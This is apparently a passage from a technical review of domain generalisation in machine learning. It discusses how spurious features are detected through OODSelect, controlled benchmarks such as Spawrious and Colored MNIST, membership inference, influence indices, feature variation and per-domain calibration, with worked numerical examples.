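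This can happen in a variant of the earlier example where the nuisance feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the sources and 3 in the target. An early checkpoint ignores the nuisance feature but has not fully learned the stable one, so its scores contain extra noise of variance 1. Its accuracy is 76.0% in both domains. A later checkpoint has fully learned the stable feature, but memorising some mislabelled examples has also led it to put a weight of 1 on the nuisance feature. Accuracy rises to 84.0% on the sources, where the nuisance feature hardly varies, and falls to 62.4% on the target, where it varies a great deal. Yet the nuisance feature is unrelated to the label in both domains, so it is not spurious in the sense used here.

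Wrong labels in the target cause a more direct problem for OODSelect. In a two-class task, a model that gives the true answer 80% of the time agrees with a wrong label 20% of the time, while a model that is right 90% of the time agrees with it only 10% of the time. Better models therefore score worse on mislabelled examples, so a search for an inverse correlation should find those examples first.

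Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested the examples that the most models got wrong. Correlations on these were mostly near zero, and they conclude that their method does not confuse spurious features with label noise or general difficulty. This check is weaker than it sounds. The smallest subsets probably have a correlation of zero because every model gets nearly every example wrong, which leaves no differences to correlate. Some larger subsets have negative correlations, such as −0.44 for 7,500 chest X-rays and −0.51 for 500 images from hospital 5 of Camelyon17.

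Another result in the paper is better evidence that wrong labels don't cause the inverse relation, at least for photographs. The researchers tested models trained on images and text but not on these sources. These models' accuracy on the selected subsets correlated positively with their source accuracy, at 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS and 0.84 for TerraIncognita. If most of the informative examples had wrong labels, the better models should have scored worse on them here too. The inverse relation seems more likely to come from something the other models learned from the sources. The researchers warn against concluding that the image-text models are robust, since both sets of images may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if the benchmarks were in their training data.

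### When using every feature wins

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Nastl and Hardt, who found on tabular data that unrestricted models beat those limited to causal features, even in new domains. This could mean either that restricting a model to stable features is unnecessary, or that these domains lack harmful shifts and so could not have shown the benefit of a restriction.

In the example with two features, a target with $c=0.8$ produces the same result. The model that uses both features leads by 8.0 points on the sources and by 5.7 points on the target, even though one of the correlations is weaker there. At $c=0$ it would trail by 8.1 points. Nastl and Hardt's comparison therefore suggests that the shifts in their targets are too small to reach the crossover, whatever mixture of stable and spurious features the larger models used. It cannot show how those models would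 perform under shifts large enough to pass the crossover.

The result is still useful because it held across several fields. Anyone who expects the new domain to differ in similar ways has good reason to use every feature. Those who favour a restricted model should be able to name a plausible change that would reverse the ranking, such as a new treatment policy that removes the link between chest tubes and collapsed lungs. Otherwise, they would be giving up accuracy for protection they may never need.

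Some researchers go further and argue that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps across the target as a whole. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that a widespread bias, such as an association between occupation and gender, can appear in both the sources and the target. A model that relies on it will then have good average accuracy but fail the people who do not fit the pattern. The disagreement is partly about how to divide the data into domains. The feature may appear stable if the whole target counts as one domain, but it fails when those people are treated as a separate domain.

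### Benchmarks with a built-in reversal

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by building the shift into the data. Waterbirds does this with backgrounds, as does Spawrious, a dataset of artificially generated dog photographs that Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Spawrious, particular breeds appear against particular backgrounds during training, and the pairings change in the test domains. Its designers can therefore control the strength of the spurious correlation, which isn't possible with camera-trap photographs.

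A controlled shift does not help expose spurious features if the candidate models are too alike. The Spawrious paper reports no correlation, positive or inverse, between source and target accuracy, with all methods reaching 98–99% on the sources. Teney and colleagues object that the experiment could not have found one, because every method had been trained and tuned for the highest source accuracy and the plot therefore covered only a narrow range of source accuracies. Including earlier checkpoints or deliberately varied ones would have been a fairer test.

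The amount of training data also affects what a controlled benchmark reveals. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports target accuracy on a version of Colored MNIST for two sizes of training set, averaged over five seeds:

| Training examples | ERM | IRM | Model trained on greyscale images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |

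ERM is 13 points behind the greyscale model with 500 examples but three points behind with 2,000, and IRM's advantage over ERM shrinks from three points to one. More data would not have helped ERM in the original version, where label noise meant that colour predicted the label better than shape did on the sources. A greyscale model could not reach 93% with that much noise, so shape must predict the label much better in this version. A network that learns shape well then gains little from using colour. To expose reliance on a spurious feature, a benchmark therefore needs both a changed correlation and a stable feature that is noisy enough, or hard enough to learn, that models tend to use the spurious one.

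The same paper contrasts datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, whose spurious signals are simple and shift strongly, with DomainBed, whose shifts are typically subtler and involve many features at once. Methods that compare groups or simple statistics across domains are better suited to the simple, strong shifts. A method that ignores colour when colour is the only spurious feature may not help when a hospital's scanner settings, patient mix and labelling habits all change together.

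## Measures of feature stability to set beside accuracy

Accuracy on a held-out domain gives no warning of a spurious feature that the domain does not expose, so researchers have proposed other measures to report alongside it. One compares a model's loss on its training data with its loss on the target. Others use only source data and check whether the source domains give different results for the model's final layer, its features or its probabilities. Most of these measures can be calculated by hand for the slab data and for the two-number version of Colored MNIST, in which the model's only inputs are a digit's shape and colour. Those calculations are new unless a paper is credited.

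### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to guess whether a particular example was in a model's training data. Such attacks are a privacy risk if, for instance, the data came from patients. Mahajan and colleagues proposed using the attack's success rate as a measure of feature stability.

Their attack needs only the model's loss on each example. The attacker takes a sample of training examples, calculates their mean loss $\tau$, and guesses that any example with a loss below $\tau$ was in the training data. The researchers tested the attack on new samples, half from the training data and half from the target domain, so random guessing would be right half the time. The attack can therefore succeed either because the model memorised its training data or because its losses change in the new domain.

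The researchers' argument for a link with stable features starts from the distribution of the loss $\ell$:

$$p(\ell) = \sum_x p(\ell \mid x)\, p(x).$$

A new domain changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$. If the model relies on features whose relation to the label stays the same, its losses should change less, which gives the attacker less information.

The ideal slab models show the limits of this argument. The table is based on the assumptions that no model memorises anything and that a model using the linear feature is completely confident when that feature is informative.

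| Model | Accuracy, $p=0.2$ | Attack accuracy, $p=0.2$ | Accuracy, $p=0.9$ | Attack accuracy, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-only | 90% | 57.5% | 55% | 92.5% |
| Slab-only | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Combined | 98% | 57.5% | 91% | 92.5% |

On the near target, the attack separates the linear-only and slab-only models, which accuracy cannot do. But the combined model scores the same as the linear-only model, although the combined model uses the linear feature in a stable way. The combined model has higher losses on examples where the linear value is uninformative, and the target contains more of these examples. Attack accuracy can therefore rise just because the target has more hard examples.

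Mahajan and colleagues found that attack accuracy tracked feature use in trained networks. It fell as the linear-randomised AUC rose on both slab targets, whereas target accuracy was misleading on the near one. On rotated digits and clothing, attack accuracy and mean rank put the methods in the same order. Random-Match, for example, was more accurate on the target than IRM but easier to attack. The digit result is weaker evidence, because mean rank also penalises a network for discarding harmless differences between individual digits.

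The drop in accuracy from sources to target is a simpler measure that sometimes gives the same information as the attack. If a model is equally confident in all its answers, its loss has one value when it is right and a higher one when it is wrong. The attacker then guesses that every correct answer belongs to a training example, and attack accuracy equals 50% plus half the drop. In the two-number data, with colour wrong on 20% of target images, attack accuracy is 52.5% for a colour-only model and 50% for a shape-only one. The colour-only model has the higher target accuracy, 80% to 75%, so the attack is the better guide to features here. But with 400 examples of each kind, the number used for the slab data, each attack accuracy has a standard error of more than a point, so the difference between the two models' attack accuracies could easily be due to chance.

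The attack and the accuracy drop can rank models differently when confidence varies. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with two models that have the same losses on the training data. In an invented example that follows the paper's pattern, both models give the correct class a probability of 0.95 on every training example, a loss of 0.05. On the target, model A gives the correct class the same probability for 70% of examples and gets the rest wrong. Model B gets every target example right, but with a probability of only 0.6, a loss of 0.51. The attacker recognises all of B's target examples by their higher losses, but mistakes 70% of A's for training examples. If a loss equal to the threshold counts as a training example, attack accuracy is 65% for A and 100% for B, although B is 30 points more accurate on the target. The researchers compare B to Random-Match on the digits and A to CSD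 on one collection of chest X-rays.

Model B's higher losses could mean that it relies on unstable features, or only that it is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Low attack accuracy is also ambiguous. Mahajan and colleagues trained ERM on rotated digits with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any single example affects the model, and attack accuracy fell substantially at every noise level they tried. This noise hides individual training examples but does not specifically discourage the model from using spurious features.

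The attacker also needs labels for the target examples to calculate their losses, and anyone with those labels can measure target accuracy too. Like accuracy, the result depends on which target the examples come from. Mahajan and colleagues could check the measure only on data where they knew the stable features. On the CheXpert X-rays, CSD's accuracy dropped more than MatchDG's, but the two were about equally easy to attack. The researchers speculated that CSD had learned stable features, but they could not test this.

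The researchers also tried an attack aimed at one known attribute, in which a small classifier predicted from a network's output probabilities whether the digit had been coloured. It was right 97.7% of the time for ERM, 92.4% for CSD, 83.0% for Random-Match and 69.9% for Perfect-Match. The paper gives 50% as the baseline, but about 70% of the digits were coloured, so if the attack's sample had the same mix, always guessing "coloured" would do as well as the attack did on Perfect-Match. The attack correctly ranked Perfect-Match as the network least affected by colour. However, it ranked Random-Match ahead of CSD, even though Random-Match lost more accuracy when the researchers permuted the colours. The two measures can disagree because colour can change a network's confidence, which the attack can detect, without changing its answer.

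### The influence of each source domain

The index that Ye and colleagues proposed in their paper on influence functions needs only source data. If a model treats all its source domains alike, giving slightly more weight to any one of them should change the model in the same way. The researchers keep the network's feature extractor fixed and consider only the parameters $\gamma$ of the final part. The influence of domain $d$ is

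$$I_d = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\gamma R_d(f),$$

where $R_d$ is the average loss in that domain and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training objective, including any penalty. $I_d$ gives the direction and rate at which $\gamma$ would move if the domain counted for slightly more. The index is the logarithm of the size of the covariance matrix of these influences, measured by its largest eigenvalue:

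$$V = \ln \big\| \mathrm{Cov}_d(I_d) \big\|_2.$$

A low index value means the domains pull the final layer in similar directions. Leaving out the feature extractor made the calculation up to 2,000 times faster. Ye and colleagues argue that it also makes the index more meaningful, because an extractor may have to work differently in each domain to produce the same feature.

The paper includes a variant of the earlier regression with a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$, in which the noise in $Y$ has variance 1 everywhere and the noise in $X_2$ varies between domains. If the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one source domain and 3 in the other, least squares gives $X_1$ a coefficient of 2/3 and $X_2$ a coefficient of 1/3. Giving more weight to the first domain, where $X_2$ is less noisy, would increase the coefficient on $X_2$ at a rate of 1/9, and giving more to the second would reduce it at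 the same rate. The index for this predictor is −3.7. For the causal predictor, which uses only $X_1$, the two domains' influences are identical and the index is minus infinity.

The index has no natural scale, so Ye and colleagues compare it with a shuffled baseline. They pool the source examples, divide them at random into the same number of artificial domains, and recalculate the index. They first require good accuracy, since a model that has learned nothing can also treat every domain alike. If an accurate model's index is well above the baseline, the model uses features that vary among the sources. If an ERM model is already close to the baseline, they recommend collecting more varied domains instead of trying another training method.

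The index worked well on Colored MNIST. In one experiment, the researchers trained 501 ERM networks on sets of five source domains and varied how far apart the domains' colour error rates were. The index had a correlation of 0.99 with this spacing. In another, they trained IRM and REx networks with penalties from 0 to 1,000, and the index's correlation with worst-domain accuracy was between −0.84 and −0.98. With strong IRM penalties the index was sometimes unstable, because $H$ was almost impossible to invert.

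It was less informative on the photographs in VLCS. The table shows the results with two of the four collections left out in turn, and worst-domain accuracy is the lowest over all four:

| Collection left out | Method | Source validation accuracy | Index | Worst-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | ERM | 83.3% | 1.8 | 62.8% |
| | Mixup | 84.2% | 2.6 | 63.9% |
| | Group DRO | 80.7% | 5.1 | 60.2% |
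| LabelMe | ERM | 84.6% | 1.9 | 61.5% |
| | Mixup | 84.9% | 2.4 | 62.1% |
| | Group DRO | 82.8% | 4.9 | 61.6% |

With SUN left out, the index was close to the baseline for ERM and Mixup and clearly above it for group DRO. Ye and colleagues correctly predicted from this that group DRO would have lower worst-domain accuracy. With LabelMe left out, group DRO's index was again far above ERM's, but its worst-domain accuracy was no lower. Mixup had a higher index than ERM whichever collection was left out, yet was slightly more accurate in three of the four cases. Selecting by source validation accuracy already gave the best method in all four, so the index did not improve the choice. The index might still have provided some information about features, but nobody knows which features are stable in these photographs.

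Ye and colleagues also considered using the IRM penalty as the measure. With SUN left out, the penalty averaged zero for IRM networks that had failed to learn the task. It was also higher for Mixup than for ERM, although the two were about equally accurate. A low penalty is poor evidence that a network trained to reduce it has learned stable features.

### Accuracy minus feature variation

A feature that varies a little among the sources may vary much more elsewhere. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to describe how much more. They define the variation of a feature $\phi$ over a set of domains $\mathcal{D}$ as

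$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{D}) = \max_y \sup_{d,d'\in\mathcal{D}} \rho\big(P_d(\phi\mid y),\, P_{d'}(\phi\mid y)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a distance between distributions. With total variation distance, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Like class-conditional matching, this compares the feature given the label, whereas the earlier definition of stability concerns the label given the feature.

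In Colored MNIST, the variation of colour between two domains is the difference in how often colour predicts the wrong label. This is 0.1 between the usual source domains and 0.8 once the reversed domain is included, while the variation of shape is zero. The paper also defines informativeness, which measures how well a feature separates the classes in the domain where it separates them least. Over the two source domains, colour scores 0.6 and shape 0.5, so the spurious feature is more informative.

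An expansion function $s$ sets a limit on how much the variation can grow:

$$\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{D}_{\text{all}}) \le s\big(\mathcal{V}(\phi,\mathcal{D}_{\text{source}})\big) \quad \text{for every sufficiently informative } \phi.$$

The function must be increasing, satisfy $s(x)\ge x$, and approach zero as $x$ does. The researchers call a problem learnable if such a function exists. For Colored MNIST, they prove that the function can multiply $x$ by the ratio of the two ranges of colour error, which is eight with the usual three domains.

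For a network with a linear final layer and a bounded loss, they prove that the highest loss over all domains exceeds the highest source loss by at most a constant times $s(\mathcal{V}^{\sup})$. Here $\mathcal{V}^{\sup}$ is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the network's features. The bound for other final layers raises $s$ to the power $\alpha^2/(\alpha+k)^2$, where $k$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ describes how quickly their distributions tail off. The networks in the experiments have 2,048 features, so with $\alpha=100$ the exponent is about 0.002, and the bound hardly shrinks until the variation is almost zero.

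Calculating $s$ requires data from the target domain as well as the sources. The researchers used both to estimate it for Office-Home from about two million features. Some features with little information about the class were almost constant across the sources but varied a great deal in the target, so no expansion function existed for the full set. One did exist when the researchers kept only features with an informativeness of at least 0.15.

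The theory suggests choosing the model with the highest value of

$$\text{Acc}(f) - r_0\,\mathcal{V}(f),$$

where $\text{Acc}(f)$ is source validation accuracy and $\mathcal{V}(f)$ is the average variation of the network's individual features. The weight $r_0$ is the standard deviation of accuracy divided by that of variation, over the candidates within ten points of the best accuracy. Averaging over individual features can miss changes in how they combine. Two features might each look the same in every domain, yet usually agree with each other in one domain and disagree in another.

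The researchers trained 200 networks for each target in three benchmarks, using ERM and four other methods. Compared with validation accuracy alone, the criterion raised average target accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS. Accuracy rose on nine of the 12 targets, fell on one and was unchanged on two. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from three targets, and each comparison used only one selected network per rule, so the averages are less certain than you might expect from the number of trained networks.

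Setting $r_0$ this way can also cancel the benefit when a shortcut is strong. In Colored MNIST, a model that follows colour on a share $r$ of images has a source accuracy of $0.75 + 0.10r$, and its predictions have a variation of $0.10r$. The two quantities have the same spread, so $r_0$ is 1 and every model scores 0.75. The same tie occurs whenever accuracy rises linearly with variation. Selecting for low variation alone would have picked the shape-only model. In the researchers' own experiment on Colored MNIST, out-of-distribution accuracy tended to fall as either variation or validation accuracy rose.

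### Calibration in every source domain

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For a yes-or-no label, being calibrated in every source domain means

$$P_d\big(y=1 \mid f(x)=q\big) = q \quad \text{for every source domain } d \text{ and every output } q.$$

This implies that the model's output is a stable feature as defined earlier. In 2021, Wald, Feder and colleagues related calibration across domains to invariant prediction under explicit assumptions, according to Liu and colleagues' summary of their work.

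In the two-number data, a colour-only model that always gives its answer a probability of 85% is calibrated on the pooled sources. But it is right 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, so it is miscalibrated by five percentage points in each. A shape-only model that always gives 75% is calibrated in both. Calibration can also distinguish models with the same accuracy, such as those in the example by Kamath and colleagues, where colour affected only the size of the outputs.

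In their paper on influence functions, Ye and colleagues tested a closely related quantity, the conditional mutual information between the domain and the label given the model's prediction. It is zero if the domain adds no information about the label beyond what the prediction gives. On Colored MNIST, its exact value had a correlation of about −0.99 with worst-domain accuracy. But even a good measure can be useless if it is too hard to estimate. When they used an existing estimation method, the correlation was only −0.08 for REx networks and −0.12 for IRM networks.

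Choosing models by calibration also requires a minimum accuracy. A model that gives every image a probability of 50% is calibrated wherever the two classes are equally common. Wald and colleagues therefore chose the model with the lowest average calibration error among those whose source accuracy was above a threshold. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues applied a similar rule to checkpoints from a single training run. When they left out the accuracy requirement on Office-Home, the checkpoint ranked best by calibration error was the one from step 0, before any training, in 94.4% of runs, and average target accuracy was 2.55%.

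Their full rule keeps the checkpoints within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy. For each one, it calculates the log loss and a calibration error averaged over classes, then rescales both so that the best remaining checkpoint scores 0 and the worst scores 1. It picks the checkpoint whose worse score of the two is lowest. The researchers developed the rule on PACS and evaluated it on 360 runs with Office-Home and TerraIncognita, although they had not settled how to combine the two scores beforehand. The table gives the average change on the target compared with choosing by source accuracy:

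| Target measure | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.21 points | −0.06 to 0.50 |
| Calibration error (×100) | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.09 |
| Calibration error averaged over classes (×100) | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Log loss | −0.030 | −0.048 to −0.012 |

The probabilities improved slightly on average, but the effect on accuracy is uncertain. Log loss and class-averaged calibration error both improved for all five training methods on Office-Home, but for only three on TerraIncognita. Combining the two scores was not clearly better than using either one alone.

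The improvement need not come from better features. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, which changes its confidence but not its features or its chosen class. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling lowered the calibration error of the most accurate checkpoint from 5.58 to 5.00. Their selection rule alone lowered it to 5.48, and the two together lowered it to 4.99. Temperature scaling therefore helped more than choosing a different checkpoint, and adding the selection rule to it reduced the error by only another 0.01.

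The accuracy requirement also limits which stable models the rule can select. In Colored MNIST, the shape-only model is ten points less accurate on the sources than the colour-only model, so a tolerance of half a point would discard it before anyone checked its calibration. The rule could help with networks like those of D'Amour and colleagues, which had almost the same source accuracy but relied on a shortcut to different degrees. Liu and colleagues did not measure feature use, so it is still unclear whether the rule does help.

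### Predicting accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate a model's accuracy on a target domain from unlabelled examples, for instance by using the model's average confidence on them. *ODP-Bench*, a benchmark of such methods from ICCV 2025, found that most worked well on synthetic corruptions but poorly on natural shifts, which are the usual concern in domain generalisation.

Even a perfect prediction of accuracy would not identify stable features, because the colour-only model would still rank first on any target below the crossover shift.

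Unlabelled data may also not show which feature has changed. If colour is wrong on 90% of target images and shape on 25%, the two agree on 30% of them. They would also agree on 30% if colour were wrong on 10% and shape on 75%. The unlabelled images would look identical, but the colour-only model would be 10% accurate in the first case and 90% accurate in the second. The low agreement is still evidence that something has changed, since colour and shape agree on 65% to 70% of images in the usual sources. Identifying which feature failed requires some labels or an assumption about which feature is stable.

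### When all the sources share a shortcut

The measures based on source data detect a spurious feature only if its relation to the label differs between the sources. In the regression example, if the noise in $X_2$ had variance 2 in both sources instead of 1 and 3, least squares would give the same weights as before, including 1/3 on $X_2$, but the influence index would be minus infinity.

The same thing happens in Colored MNIST if colour is wrong on 15% of images in both sources, instead of 10% in one and 20% in the other. The table uses squared loss for the influence index and assumes unlimited data. The attack uses a target where colour is wrong on 90% of images.

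| Measure | Colour-only, sources at 10% and 20% | Colour-only, both sources at 15% | Shape-only, either pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence index | −4.6 | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |
| Variation | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibration gap in each source | 5 points | 0 | 0 |
| Membership attack accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Accuracy with colours randomised | 50% | 50% | 75% |

In the middle column, the colour-only model scores perfectly on all three source-only measures. Ye and colleagues describe an extreme version of this in their theoretical paper. In all the sources, every image labelled 0 has a red background and every image labelled 1 has a blue one, and the pairing reverses in the target. No expansion function exists in this case, and nothing in the training data shows whether the task is to recognise the digit or the colour.

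The membership attack still detects the problem because it uses examples from the target. On a target where colour was also wrong on 15% of images, the attack's accuracy would be 50% for both models.

Randomising the colours works even with a single source domain and no target data, because it breaks the correlation directly. But the researcher must already suspect colour and be able to change it without changing the digit. The source-only measures can give a warning about a feature that nobody has suspected, if it varies among the sources. Randomising is easy for a column in a table of patient records. It is harder for the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs, because someone would have to edit the tubes out convincingly or find enough images of patients not yet treated.
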